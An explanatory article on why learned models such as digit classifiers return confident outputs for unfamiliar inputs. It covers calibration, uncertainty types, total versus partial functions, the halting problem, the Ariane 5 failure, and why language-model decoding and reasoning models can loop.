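# How Learned Models Behave on Unfamiliar Inputs When They Always Return an Output

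## What a learned model is and what makes an input unfamiliar

A learned model, such as a neural network or decision tree, is a function whose numerical settings come from fitting it to example data. To build a program that reads handwritten digits, a developer collects thousands of images labelled with the right answers, rather than writing rules for the loop of a 6 or the bar of a 7. An optimisation procedure then searches for settings that make the function's outputs match the labels. The resulting model usually works well on new images of handwritten digits, but it also returns a digit for any other kind of image. If it is given a photograph of a shoe, shrunk to the right size and turned grey, it might return "8", and it often assigns a high probability to such an answer.

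This happens even when the classifier is working as designed, because it has ten possible answers and "not a digit" is not among them. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive article from 2023, uses nearly the same example, a shoe labelled "2" with 100% confidence, and attributes this to the fixed list of classes. The fixed list explains why the classifier returns some digit, but not why its confidence is 100%, since the ten classes could each get 10%.

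### Fitting a function to examples

The usual digit collection is MNIST, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 held back for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the model receives it as a list of 784 numbers. Training a neural network starts from random settings. The procedure computes the network's output for a batch of images, measures how little probability went to the correct labels, and adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that would have increased that probability. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. The quantity it minimises is calculated only from training images, none of which shows a shoe, so training does not directly constrain the network's output for a shoe.

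*ELVAE* (2026), a paper on image generation, includes a small digit classifier with 784 inputs, a layer of 256 units, a layer of 128 and ten outputs. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the 784 pixel values by 784 weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with those 256 results, and the last layer computes ten weighted sums, called logits, one per digit. The classifier has about 235,000 adjustable numbers and gets 94.79% of the test digits right.

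A decision tree classifies an image through a chain of comparisons, such as whether pixel 350 is darker than some threshold. Each result determines which branch the image follows and which pixel is checked next. Training chooses pixels and thresholds that sort the digits well by the end of each branch, called a leaf, and each leaf stores the mix of training digits that reached it. If 38 of the 40 digits in a leaf were 8s, the tree labels every later image that reaches that leaf "8" with a probability of 95%. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) reports that a tree limited to ten comparisons per image classifies 87.3% of the digits correctly. An image of a shoe also consists of pixels, so it goes through the same comparisons and reaches a leaf.

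Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones, so the network uses softmax to turn them into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results. With only three classes, "1", "7" and "8", the shoe might produce logits of 0, 1 and 4. The exponentials are then 1, 2.72 and 54.60, which add up to 58.32, so the probabilities are 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. The network's answer is "8", and the largest probability, 93.6%, is the softmax confidence.

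The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits gives −10, −9 and −6 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. An image that scores badly for every digit can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well for a single digit. Because the logits are exponentiated, small gaps also become large ratios. A lead of 3 over the runner-up makes the top class about 20 times as probable, and a lead of 5 about 148 times.

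In *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model* (2018), Emilien Dupont trained a small network to classify digits with about 98% accuracy, then gave it a picture of a chicken. The network classified the chicken as a "5" with 99.9% confidence. To check whether this was a fluke, Dupont ran 10,000 images of clothing and shoes through the same network. It assigned 63.4% of them to a digit class with more than 99% confidence, and 88.9% with more than 75%. These figures describe only one network. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that when different networks trained on the same data are given the same unfamiliar image, one can spread its probability widely across the classes while another concentrates it.

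### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. For MNIST, that means digits written by particular groups of people, then scanned, scaled and centred in a particular way. An in-distribution (ID) input is a new draw from this distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, or is very unlikely under the training distribution. Test scores such as 94.79% rest on the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption.

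Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are hard to define exactly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) defines them as inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region where it places any probability. Nobody can write down that region for handwritten eights. The looser definition, "very unlikely" inputs, would include an 8 in bizarre handwriting even though it came from the same source as the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such outliers from OOD inputs because a rare input does not necessarily mean that the distribution has changed. In experiments, researchers mostly avoid the problem by taking their OOD images from another dataset.

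Whether an image is unfamiliar also depends on the model's training set, so it cannot be determined from the image alone. Dupont's clothing pictures came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of clothes and shoes in the same format as the digits. For a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, the digits are the unfamiliar inputs. In *EQUINE Image Classification Example*, a software tutorial from MIT-LL Responsible AI, a clothing classifier with 91.3% accuracy confidently assigns a handwritten 7 to one of its clothing classes.

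Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels still apply, as when digits are rotated or typewritten. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the model's classes, as with the shoe. What the model should do depends on the kind of shift. A rotated 7 has a right answer, and a good classifier would find it. *COOkeD* (2025) even counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier ought to handle them. No class is correct for the shoe, so the best outcome is low confidence or a refusal.

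The boundary of covariate shift is not perfectly sharp, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. A change to an image counts as covariate shift only if the image still carries enough information to recover its original label.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. A handwritten letter "B" is near-OOD for a digit classifier because it belongs to a new class but has the same pen strokes on the same blank background. The shoe is far-OOD because it belongs to a new class and also looks plainly different. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect. The boundary between near and far depends on the benchmark, and some benchmarks add further grades. Krumpl and colleagues, whose models learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as "extreme". *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust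 Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that covariate shifts can also be near or far. A slightly blurred photograph of an animal is shifted much less than a cartoon of the same animal.

### Unfamiliar, ambiguous, or just wrong

People often run the shoe together with two other sources of trouble, both of which occur on perfectly familiar data.

One is the ambiguous digit. Some people write a 1 with a long flag and some write a 7 with almost no bar, so some marks could be either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that even a person looking at the original handwriting might be unable to decide. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) deliberately generated such digits, and the classifier split its confidence between "1" and "7". That split is correct because half the people who made that mark may have meant a 1, and a better model could not remove that uncertainty.

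The other is a plain mistake, where the model misclassifies a clear, ordinary digit. *ELVAE*'s small network misclassifies about 520 of the 10,000 test digits. A larger convolutional network in the same paper, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, misclassifies 116. Some of those digits are surely ambiguous, but the rest have a right answer, and the larger network's lower count shows that a better model can classify many of them correctly.

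Using one number, the softmax confidence, to represent all of this causes a problem, which Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset to demonstrate. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and generated ones that resemble two digits at once, then tested them on images of clothing. They measured the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well, but on clothing it took arbitrary values, some as low as for a clear digit and some as high as for an ambiguous one.

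Li and colleagues have since found the same confusion in much larger models. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is defensible and the models' uncertainty is high, even though the photographs come from the familiar source. Scores based on that uncertainty barely separated these photographs from images of unknown classes. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random OOD image as less familiar than a random ID one, was only around 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Li and colleagues argue that doubt about which label applies and doubt about whether any label applies are separate quantities. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats.

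Statisticians have a related pair of terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it: a million extra digits will not settle what the writer of that mark meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and it shrinks once examples like the one in question join the training set. A common way to measure the two is to train several networks from different random starts and compare them. The entropy of their averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

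total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual networks + disagreement between them

Suppose two networks both give the ambiguous mark 50% "1" and 50% "7". Their averaged prediction and each network's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. Now suppose that one network labels the shoe "8" with certainty and the other labels it "2" with certainty. The average is again 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network alone has zero entropy and shows no uncertainty, so the whole bit comes from disagreement.

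Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty has practical uses. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the distinction to photographs of faces. Expressions that human annotators disagree about should go to a person for a decision, while images unlike the training data should be rejected. A single threshold lumps both groups together. Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately distinguishes the groups, though less cleanly than the theory suggests. Aleatoric uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.657, but epistemic uncertainty, which in principle should not track disagreement, also correlated with it at 0.586.

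Epistemic uncertainty is also different from unfamiliarity. Adding shoes to the training set would reduce epistemic uncertainty about shoes, but Li and colleagues point out that adding enough *digits* would reduce it too, because the data eventually narrow the model's settings to a single solution. The networks would then give the same output for the shoe even though no shoes had been added to the training set.

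### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the digits it labels with 90% confidence, 90% should have that label. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. If one bin has 800 images with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 97%, and the only other bin has 200 images with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028.

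Calibration is a property of averages, so a useless model can still be well calibrated. For example, a digit classifier that ignores the image and gives every digit its overall frequency, roughly 10%, is almost perfectly calibrated.

ECE is also an average over a particular distribution, so if it is measured on digits, the model's outputs on shoes do not affect it. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 digits with more than 99% confidence and gets 990 right. If we add 1,000 clothing images and they behave as Dupont's did, 634 of them will also be labeled with more than 99% confidence. Accuracy at that confidence level then falls from 99% to 61%, because only 990 of the 1,634 labels are right. Every label on the clothing is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence for those images would be zero, but with ten classes the largest softmax probability cannot fall below 10%.

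Covariate shift is a fairer test because the inputs still have right answers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained digit classifiers, then rotated and shifted the test images by increasing amounts. One method they compared, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data. It produced good calibration on ordinary test digits but did not guarantee it on the rotated and shifted ones. Most of the methods gave high-confidence answers on images that were not digits.

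Newer models have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial photographs, first clean and then under simulated cloud. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84, and expected calibration error (ECE) for the pretrained networks averaged under 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15 and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because confidence stayed too high. Cloud that covers the entire picture may well make it impossible for anyone to classify, so the drop in accuracy is understandable, but confidence should have dropped too. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not fix the overconfidence, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shift, such corrections applied after training can leave a model worse calibrated than no correction.

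Calibration does not always fail on unfamiliar inputs. Under moderate motion blur, 13 of Lehmann and colleagues' 16 networks kept their ECE below 0.2. But how well a network was calibrated on clean images barely predicted how well it was calibrated under heavy cloud. The rank correlation across the 16 networks was 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order both times.

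## Total functions, partial functions and programs that fail

A total function gives a value for every input in its stated input set, while a partial function gives no value for some inputs in that set. Division is partial on pairs of real numbers because 5/0 has no value. The square root is partial on the real numbers, since no real number squares to −4, but total on the non-negative real numbers. Whether a rule is total or partial therefore depends on its stated input set.

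A digit classifier is a total function on lists of 784 numbers, meaning that it returns a digit for every such list. The function its developer wants it to learn, which maps an image to the digit a person wrote, is partial on the same set because some of the lists are pictures of other things, such as shoes. Training fits a total function using only examples for which the partial function is defined.

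### Three ways to give no answer

An ordinary program can fail to answer in three ways. It can reject the input, as a booking form does with 31 February. It can start work and then crash on an operation it cannot carry out, such as dividing by zero when averaging an empty list of prices. It can also run forever.

A program that rejects an input usually gives a reason, and one that crashes at least leaves evidence. A program that never halts gives its user neither, because at any moment it looks the same as a slow program. People therefore set a time limit, which turns an endless run into a rejection but also cuts off some runs that would have finished.

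Theorists often treat crashes and endless runs as the same outcome. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) describes the usual convention, which adds an extra element, written ⊥, to every data type to represent both errors and non-termination. With this element, some laws of ordinary arithmetic no longer hold. If e is an expression that should produce a whole number, e − e need not equal 0, because computing e might crash or never finish.

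### Why halting is undecidable in general and trivial for a network

Nobody would need time limits if a program could examine other programs and report whether they halt. No program can do this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. Suppose somebody has written a checker H that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. Programs are text, so a program can serve as an input, even to itself. Now write a program q that takes a program p and follows these steps:

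1. Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If the report is "halts", loop forever.
3. If the report is "does not halt", stop at once.

When q runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that q halts, and it stops if H outputs that q does not halt. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program used as an input, where each entry records whether the row's program halts on the column's. Program q does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one place. This is a contradiction, because q is itself a program and must have a row.

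The result is usually credited to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. The paper proves that no procedure can decide which machines print digits forever, or whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to halting. The self-referential proof above appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

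The theorem rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but a particular program can still be shown to halt. For a neural network of fixed depth, counting the operations is enough. The small digit classifier described earlier, with layers of 256, 128 and ten units, performs 784 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 234,752 multiplications, along with a fixed number of additions, comparisons, exponentials and divisions, whether the image shows an 8, a shoe or a chicken. A decision tree with a maximum depth of ten stops after at most ten comparisons. The software contains loops, but the number of repetitions is fixed before the image arrives.

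Even the largest models return an output for every input. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) says the largest current models have about a hundred layers, and he treats a trained model as a plain circuit that is quick to evaluate. Generating text is different because a language model runs its circuit again for each new piece of text until something stops it.

Programmers can also guarantee that their programs halt by giving up some expressive power. Turner proposed a language in which every program finishes without errors. All its basic operations are total, and a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input. Such a language cannot express every computation a computer can perform, though Turner estimated that around 80% of everyday algorithms already fit the restrictions.

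Like a plain learned classifier, a hand-coded digit recogniser would normally halt on every image. Any real difference between such a classifier and ordinary software must therefore be in whether they crash or reject inputs.

### Filling the gaps

Division shows how a programmer can turn a partial function into a total one. The crudest way is to pick a value for the missing cases, such as 1/0 = 0. Many proof assistants, which are programs for checking mathematical proofs, do this. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021) defends the choice on practical grounds. Several laws then hold without exception, such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, which becomes 0 = 0 + 0 when z = 0. Others still need a condition, since x/x = 1 fails when x = 0. No contradiction follows, because the new operation is well defined, though it differs from ordinary division by giving a result when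 the divisor is zero.

In the proof assistant Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative, because the natural numbers include no negatives. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), which preserves discussions among Lean users, one user is surprised that Lean accepts 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, even though 12³ is 1728 and the sum is 1729. Another user calls such results "junk values". A junk 0 looks exactly like the 0 that Lean correctly returns for 5 − 5, so someone who forgets how the subtraction works can mistake one for the other.

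Some programming languages make the same choice. The Pony tutorial page *Divide by Zero* says that integer division by zero gives zero in Pony because programmers would otherwise have to surround every division with error-handling code. The blog post *divide by zero* argues that 1/0 = 0 is mathematically sound, but warns that what suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language. In a theorem prover, according to *Undefined values*, the choice does not affect any theorem that does not mention division. A bank's software has no such protection once a later calculation uses the zero.

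A second way is to return an explicit "no value" result. *Deceitful Contracts* gives an F# example of a division function that returns either `None` or `Some` followed by a number. Code that uses the number must first handle the case where there isn't one. Turner considered the same approach for taking the first element of a list, since an empty list has none. Turner also suggested having the caller supply a default as an extra argument.

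The remaining way to make a partial function total is to restrict its inputs to those for which it is defined. *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mulligan, 2015) describes how the proof assistant Agda does this for division. The function takes an additional input, a proof that the denominator is not zero, which Agda tries to find automatically. Without the proof, the division cannot be written.

A plain classifier resembles the first method, because it returns an answer even where the task has none, in the same format as its real answers. The filler in 1/0 = 0 is much easier to handle, since it was chosen deliberately and documented, and a program can test whether the divisor is zero before dividing. *Division safe calculation in totalised fields* (2008) offers three methods of guaranteeing that a calculation never used the filler. With the classifier, nobody decided that the shoe should be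 labelled "8", another network might return "2", and no one-line test identifies the images on which the output is filler. Narrowing the input type has the same difficulty, since a type that contains only pictures of digits would require a program that recognises pictures of digits.

### Does totality cause silent failure?

It is tempting to conclude that learned models fail silently *because* they are total. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

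1. The model returns a value for every well-formed input.
2. The task has a right answer for only some of those inputs.
3. Training constrains the model only near its data.
4. No output means "no answer".

So some outputs are meaningless, yet look like the rest.

The first premise holds only if "well-formed" excludes every input the network cannot process. A 30 × 30 image has 900 pixels, and a layer with 784 weights per unit cannot process it, so the software stops with a shape error. Such errors are common while people are writing these programs. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) cites a study of 64 real bugs in which mismatched shapes and data types were among the frequent categories. In a finished product, though, other code usually resizes every picture to 28 × 28 before the network receives it, which removes the only error that a photograph of a shoe would naturally have caused.

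Invalid numbers are a subtler exception. The usual 32-bit format for decimals cannot hold anything above roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e⁸⁹ is larger than that. A naive softmax with a logit of 89 therefore divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). Code can avoid this by first subtracting the largest logit from all of them, which keeps the exponentials small without changing the probabilities, but NaN has other causes too. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) searched automatically for bugs in the software that runs neural networks and found 19 crashes and 175 cases of NaN or inconsistent numerical results.

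Programs do not reliably treat NaN as a "no value" result, which the classifier otherwise lacks. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a function that returns the position of the largest entry in a list, but if the list contains NaN, it returns the position of the first NaN. A classifier that uses this function would therefore return "0" when all ten of its probabilities are NaN. These exceptions narrow the premise, but the digit network still returns an answer when given 784 finite numbers of ordinary size.

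The second premise holds for digits but not for many other tasks. *Where World Models Break* (2026) studies world models, networks that predict how an environment will change. In a simulated environment, every legal starting position has a true continuation, which the simulator can compute. In one case, moving to a different legal start raised the average error in predicted positions from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The error in reading a position out of the network's internal state rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so most of the problem was in the forecast itself.

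Those forecasts were wrong rather than meaningless, and totality did not cause the errors, since a perfect model would also have returned an output for every legal start. The same is true of the rotated and blurred images in the previous section. Much silent failure happens on inputs that do have a right answer, and the four-premise argument does not cover it.

Much of the value of learned models comes from returning an output for inputs that match no training example. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the training set has 60,000. Taken literally, the premise about training would make a model useless, because a model that returned answers only where training had determined them would be a lookup table. The small network gets nearly 95% of new digits right, and Fortnow lists translation, Go, protein folding and programming among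 the fields where learned models have made tremendous advances. He argues that tolerance for error is part of what makes the models powerful, because they can capture far more complex behaviour when complete accuracy isn't required.

New handwritten digits are probably still "near" the training data in some sense that pixel counts miss, but "near" then needs a definition other than "wherever the model works". Distance also doesn't always matter. A straight line fitted to points between 0 and 10 will be correct at 1,000 if the real relationship is linear, and badly wrong if it isn't. This leaves a weaker premise, that a good fit to the training examples does not by itself guarantee a good output away from the data. Something else determines what the model returns there, and it may or may not suit the task.

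The premise that a model has no output meaning "no answer" depends on a design choice. A developer can add an eleventh class for "not a digit", or a rule that returns "no answer" when the softmax confidence is too low. Either change replaces the arbitrary filler with an explicit `None`. But in the division example, the programmer knew the condition for failure and wrote it into the code, so the program returns `None` exactly when the divisor is zero. A model has to learn from examples when to use the eleventh class. If those examples are all shoes, it may still classify a picture of a chicken as "5". The weaker premise about training therefore applies to the reject output as well, and adding one does not necessarily solve the problem.

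If a classifier always returns one of ten digits, and some images show no digit, its labels for those images are meaningless. This part of the repaired argument follows from the definitions, however the classifier was trained. The definitions only partly support the claim that meaningless outputs look like meaningful ones. Both have the same format, but neither totality nor the fixed list of classes explains why the meaningless ones often have high confidence.

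### Ordinary programs fail silently too

Ordinary software can be as total as the network, so the argument is also wrong to assume that bad input to such software always leads to a visible error. For example, a programmer could write a digit recogniser that counts the closed loops in an image. It returns "8" for two loops, examines the image further if there is one, and runs a few more tests for the remaining digits. If no test succeeds, it returns "1", even if the image shows a shoe.

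A crash usually reflects a check that someone wrote. In Python, asking for the eleventh item of a ten-item list stops the program, because Python compares the position with the length of the list on every access. C does not make this comparison for its basic arrays, so a C program with the same mistake may crash, or it may carry on with whatever number is next in memory.

Software engineers sort bugs by whether the failure is visible. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which include exceptions and endless runs, from silent bugs, which produce wrong results with no error. Tools can catch crash bugs with error messages and time limits. To catch silent bugs, they would need the correct result for comparison, and no general test supplies it. These deep learning libraries are ordinary code written by people.

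Sometimes a program fails silently and the error appears only in a later program. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes data-processing scripts that loaded and analysed a dataset, then printed a success message and the location of a new file, but never saved the file. The next program failed when it tried to load it. A language model had written the scripts, but they were ordinary programs that printed the success message regardless of what had happened.

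Learned components do add a kind of failure of their own. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of silent failures in a working system built around a language model and sorts them into five classes. Only one, in which plausible fabrications build on each other, is specific to systems that produce language, and the other four could occur in a system with no learned model. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they did stop 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. The paper describes a fluent report about a nonexistent crisis as more frightening than a crash, which seems right for a user who has no reason to doubt the report.

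### Ariane 5

A program that fails visibly is not always safer than one that always returns an output. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a program that detected an error and stopped, as its specification required.

Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with two identical guidance units, each with its own computer. One was active and the other ran in parallel as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown. On Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off.

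The routine calculated a 64-bit floating-point number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The conversion is a partial function because a 16-bit signed integer cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number had never come near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

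The engineers had considered this kind of failure. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below its 80% target. They reasoned that these three had either physical limits or a large margin of safety, but this was wrong for the horizontal variable. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test covered it.

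The specification required a unit to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor after any exception. The backup unit did this first, 36.7 seconds into the sequence. The active unit was running the same software on the same motion, and it failed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the backup because it had already stopped.

The main computer then received a diagnostic pattern from the active unit and read it as flight data. It calculated a large deviation that had not occurred and swung the engine nozzles to correct it. The rocket turned so far out of line with its direction of travel that aerodynamic forces tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

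The accident contained both kinds of failure. The conversion had no value for its input, and the unit stopped. The main computer received data that was not a measurement, but the bits still formed a valid number, so it returned an ordinary-looking output, as a classifier does when given an unfamiliar image such as a shoe.

In the Ariane 5 failure, a filler value would probably have been harmless. If the conversion had returned 32,767 for any larger number, the wrong value would have stayed inside a routine that no longer mattered. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board did not propose this fix, but it said the inertial reference units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and it recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending best-effort data. This advice makes sense for a rocket in flight, which cannot pause while somebody investigates, although it runs against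 the intuition that a program should return no output when the result may be wrong.

The Board attributes the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, where one unit breaks and a working backup takes over. Both units had the same design error, so the rule switched off two pieces of equipment that were still working. The European Space Agency undertook to act on all the recommendations. Its public statement, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists a change to the guidance units so that a detected fault no longer shuts down the processor, and a review of how the launcher responds when two units fail together.

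## Models that may never finish: text generation and loops

A language model returns an output for every text it can read, as the digit classifier does for every image. But that output is only a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a full answer, a program called a decoder picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats until it picks a special end token. Each run takes a limited number of operations, but the number of runs isn't fixed, and the decoder may never pick the end token.

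### When the end token never comes

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) call a model consistent if it has zero probability of producing an infinitely long text. This is guaranteed if the probability of the end token never falls below some fixed positive value. For example, if that probability is at least 0.001 at every step, the chance that the model is still generating text after t steps is at most 0.999ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, stop with probability 1 if the decoder samples from the full list of probabilities.

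Without a floor on the end token's probability, generation may never stop, even if that probability is positive at every step. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, it starts at 50%, drops to 27%, 12% and 5%, and keeps falling quickly toward zero. Generation stops with probability 0.702, so about 30% of runs would go on forever. If the probability falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1). Generation then stops with probability 1, although its average length is infinite.

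Most decoders exclude unlikely tokens, because those tokens can make a text incoherent. For example, a model might have only two tokens, "a" with probability 0.9 at every step and an end token with probability 0.1. A decoder that samples from both stops after 10 steps on average, and the chance that it is still running after 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "a" every time and never stops. Top-p sampling selects tokens from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold, then samples only from those. With a threshold of 0.8, "a" is enough, so the decoder discards the end token and never stops.

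Many decoders also divide the logits by a temperature, as in temperature scaling. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. In the example, sampling takes 10 steps on average to finish at temperature 1, 82 steps at 0.5 and 59,050 steps at 0.2. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding.

Welleck and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For any decoder that selects only from the most likely tokens and always excludes at least one, there is a consistent model from which it produces an infinite text with probability 1. The proof constructs a small network that gives every ordinary token a positive logit and the end token a negative one. The end token's probability stays above a fixed positive minimum, so sampling from all tokens would eventually stop. But the end token always ranks last, so the restricted decoder always excludes it.

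The theorem shows only that such models exist, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained ones. With greedy decoding, a simple recurrent network reached a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of its longest training text, on about 12% of prompts, but it never reached the limit with full sampling. GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, reached a lower limit of 500 tokens on 38% of prompts with greedy decoding. Reaching a limit is what one would expect if the end token never ranked first, but it does not prove that a run would last forever.

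One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Another is to build the model so that the end token's probability can only rise. The second change eliminated GPT-2's overlong texts but raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 27.3.

### Why reasoning models loop

Texts that fail to end usually repeat themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that repetition became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words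 or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times.

At temperature 0, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. Its training examples came from a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues consider errors in learning a key cause. The student also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses on the hardest third compared with 13% on the easiest third.

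Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find a route from a starting point, through a junction with five branches, to a goal at the end of one branch, in order to study how learning errors turn into loops. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The correct branch at the junction is hard to learn. A model that cannot tell the branches apart spreads the 0.7 evenly over them, so each gets 0.14, while the jump back to the start, which is easy to learn, keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable step, so it jumps back to the start each time it reaches the junction, even though 70% of the steps in the training examples moved forward. The trained transformer reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

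Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion, and they found signs of it on a real AIME problem. OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each two-letter word was a sorted pair of letters. When QwQ-32B continued the same text from just before the final loop, it made substantial progress.

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each choice among the five branches in the training examples was random, so a perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained transformer's probabilities were slightly uneven, and the same branch ranked first on two consecutive visits to the junction 80% of the time. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same wrong branches and found the goal in only 44% of runs.

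How much a higher temperature helps depends on the size of the learning errors. When the branches were equally good, every nonzero temperature tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the routes were as short as the teacher's. At the hard junction, even after training on examples that included some wrong turns, the model averaged 67 steps at temperature 1, against 25 for a perfect learner, and its accuracy was 72%. Randomness eventually got the model out of the loop, but the model still gave too little probability to the right branch. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe temperature as a stopgap. Changing the training data can work better. When the examples slightly favoured branches not yet visited, greedy looping disappeared from the version with equally good branches.

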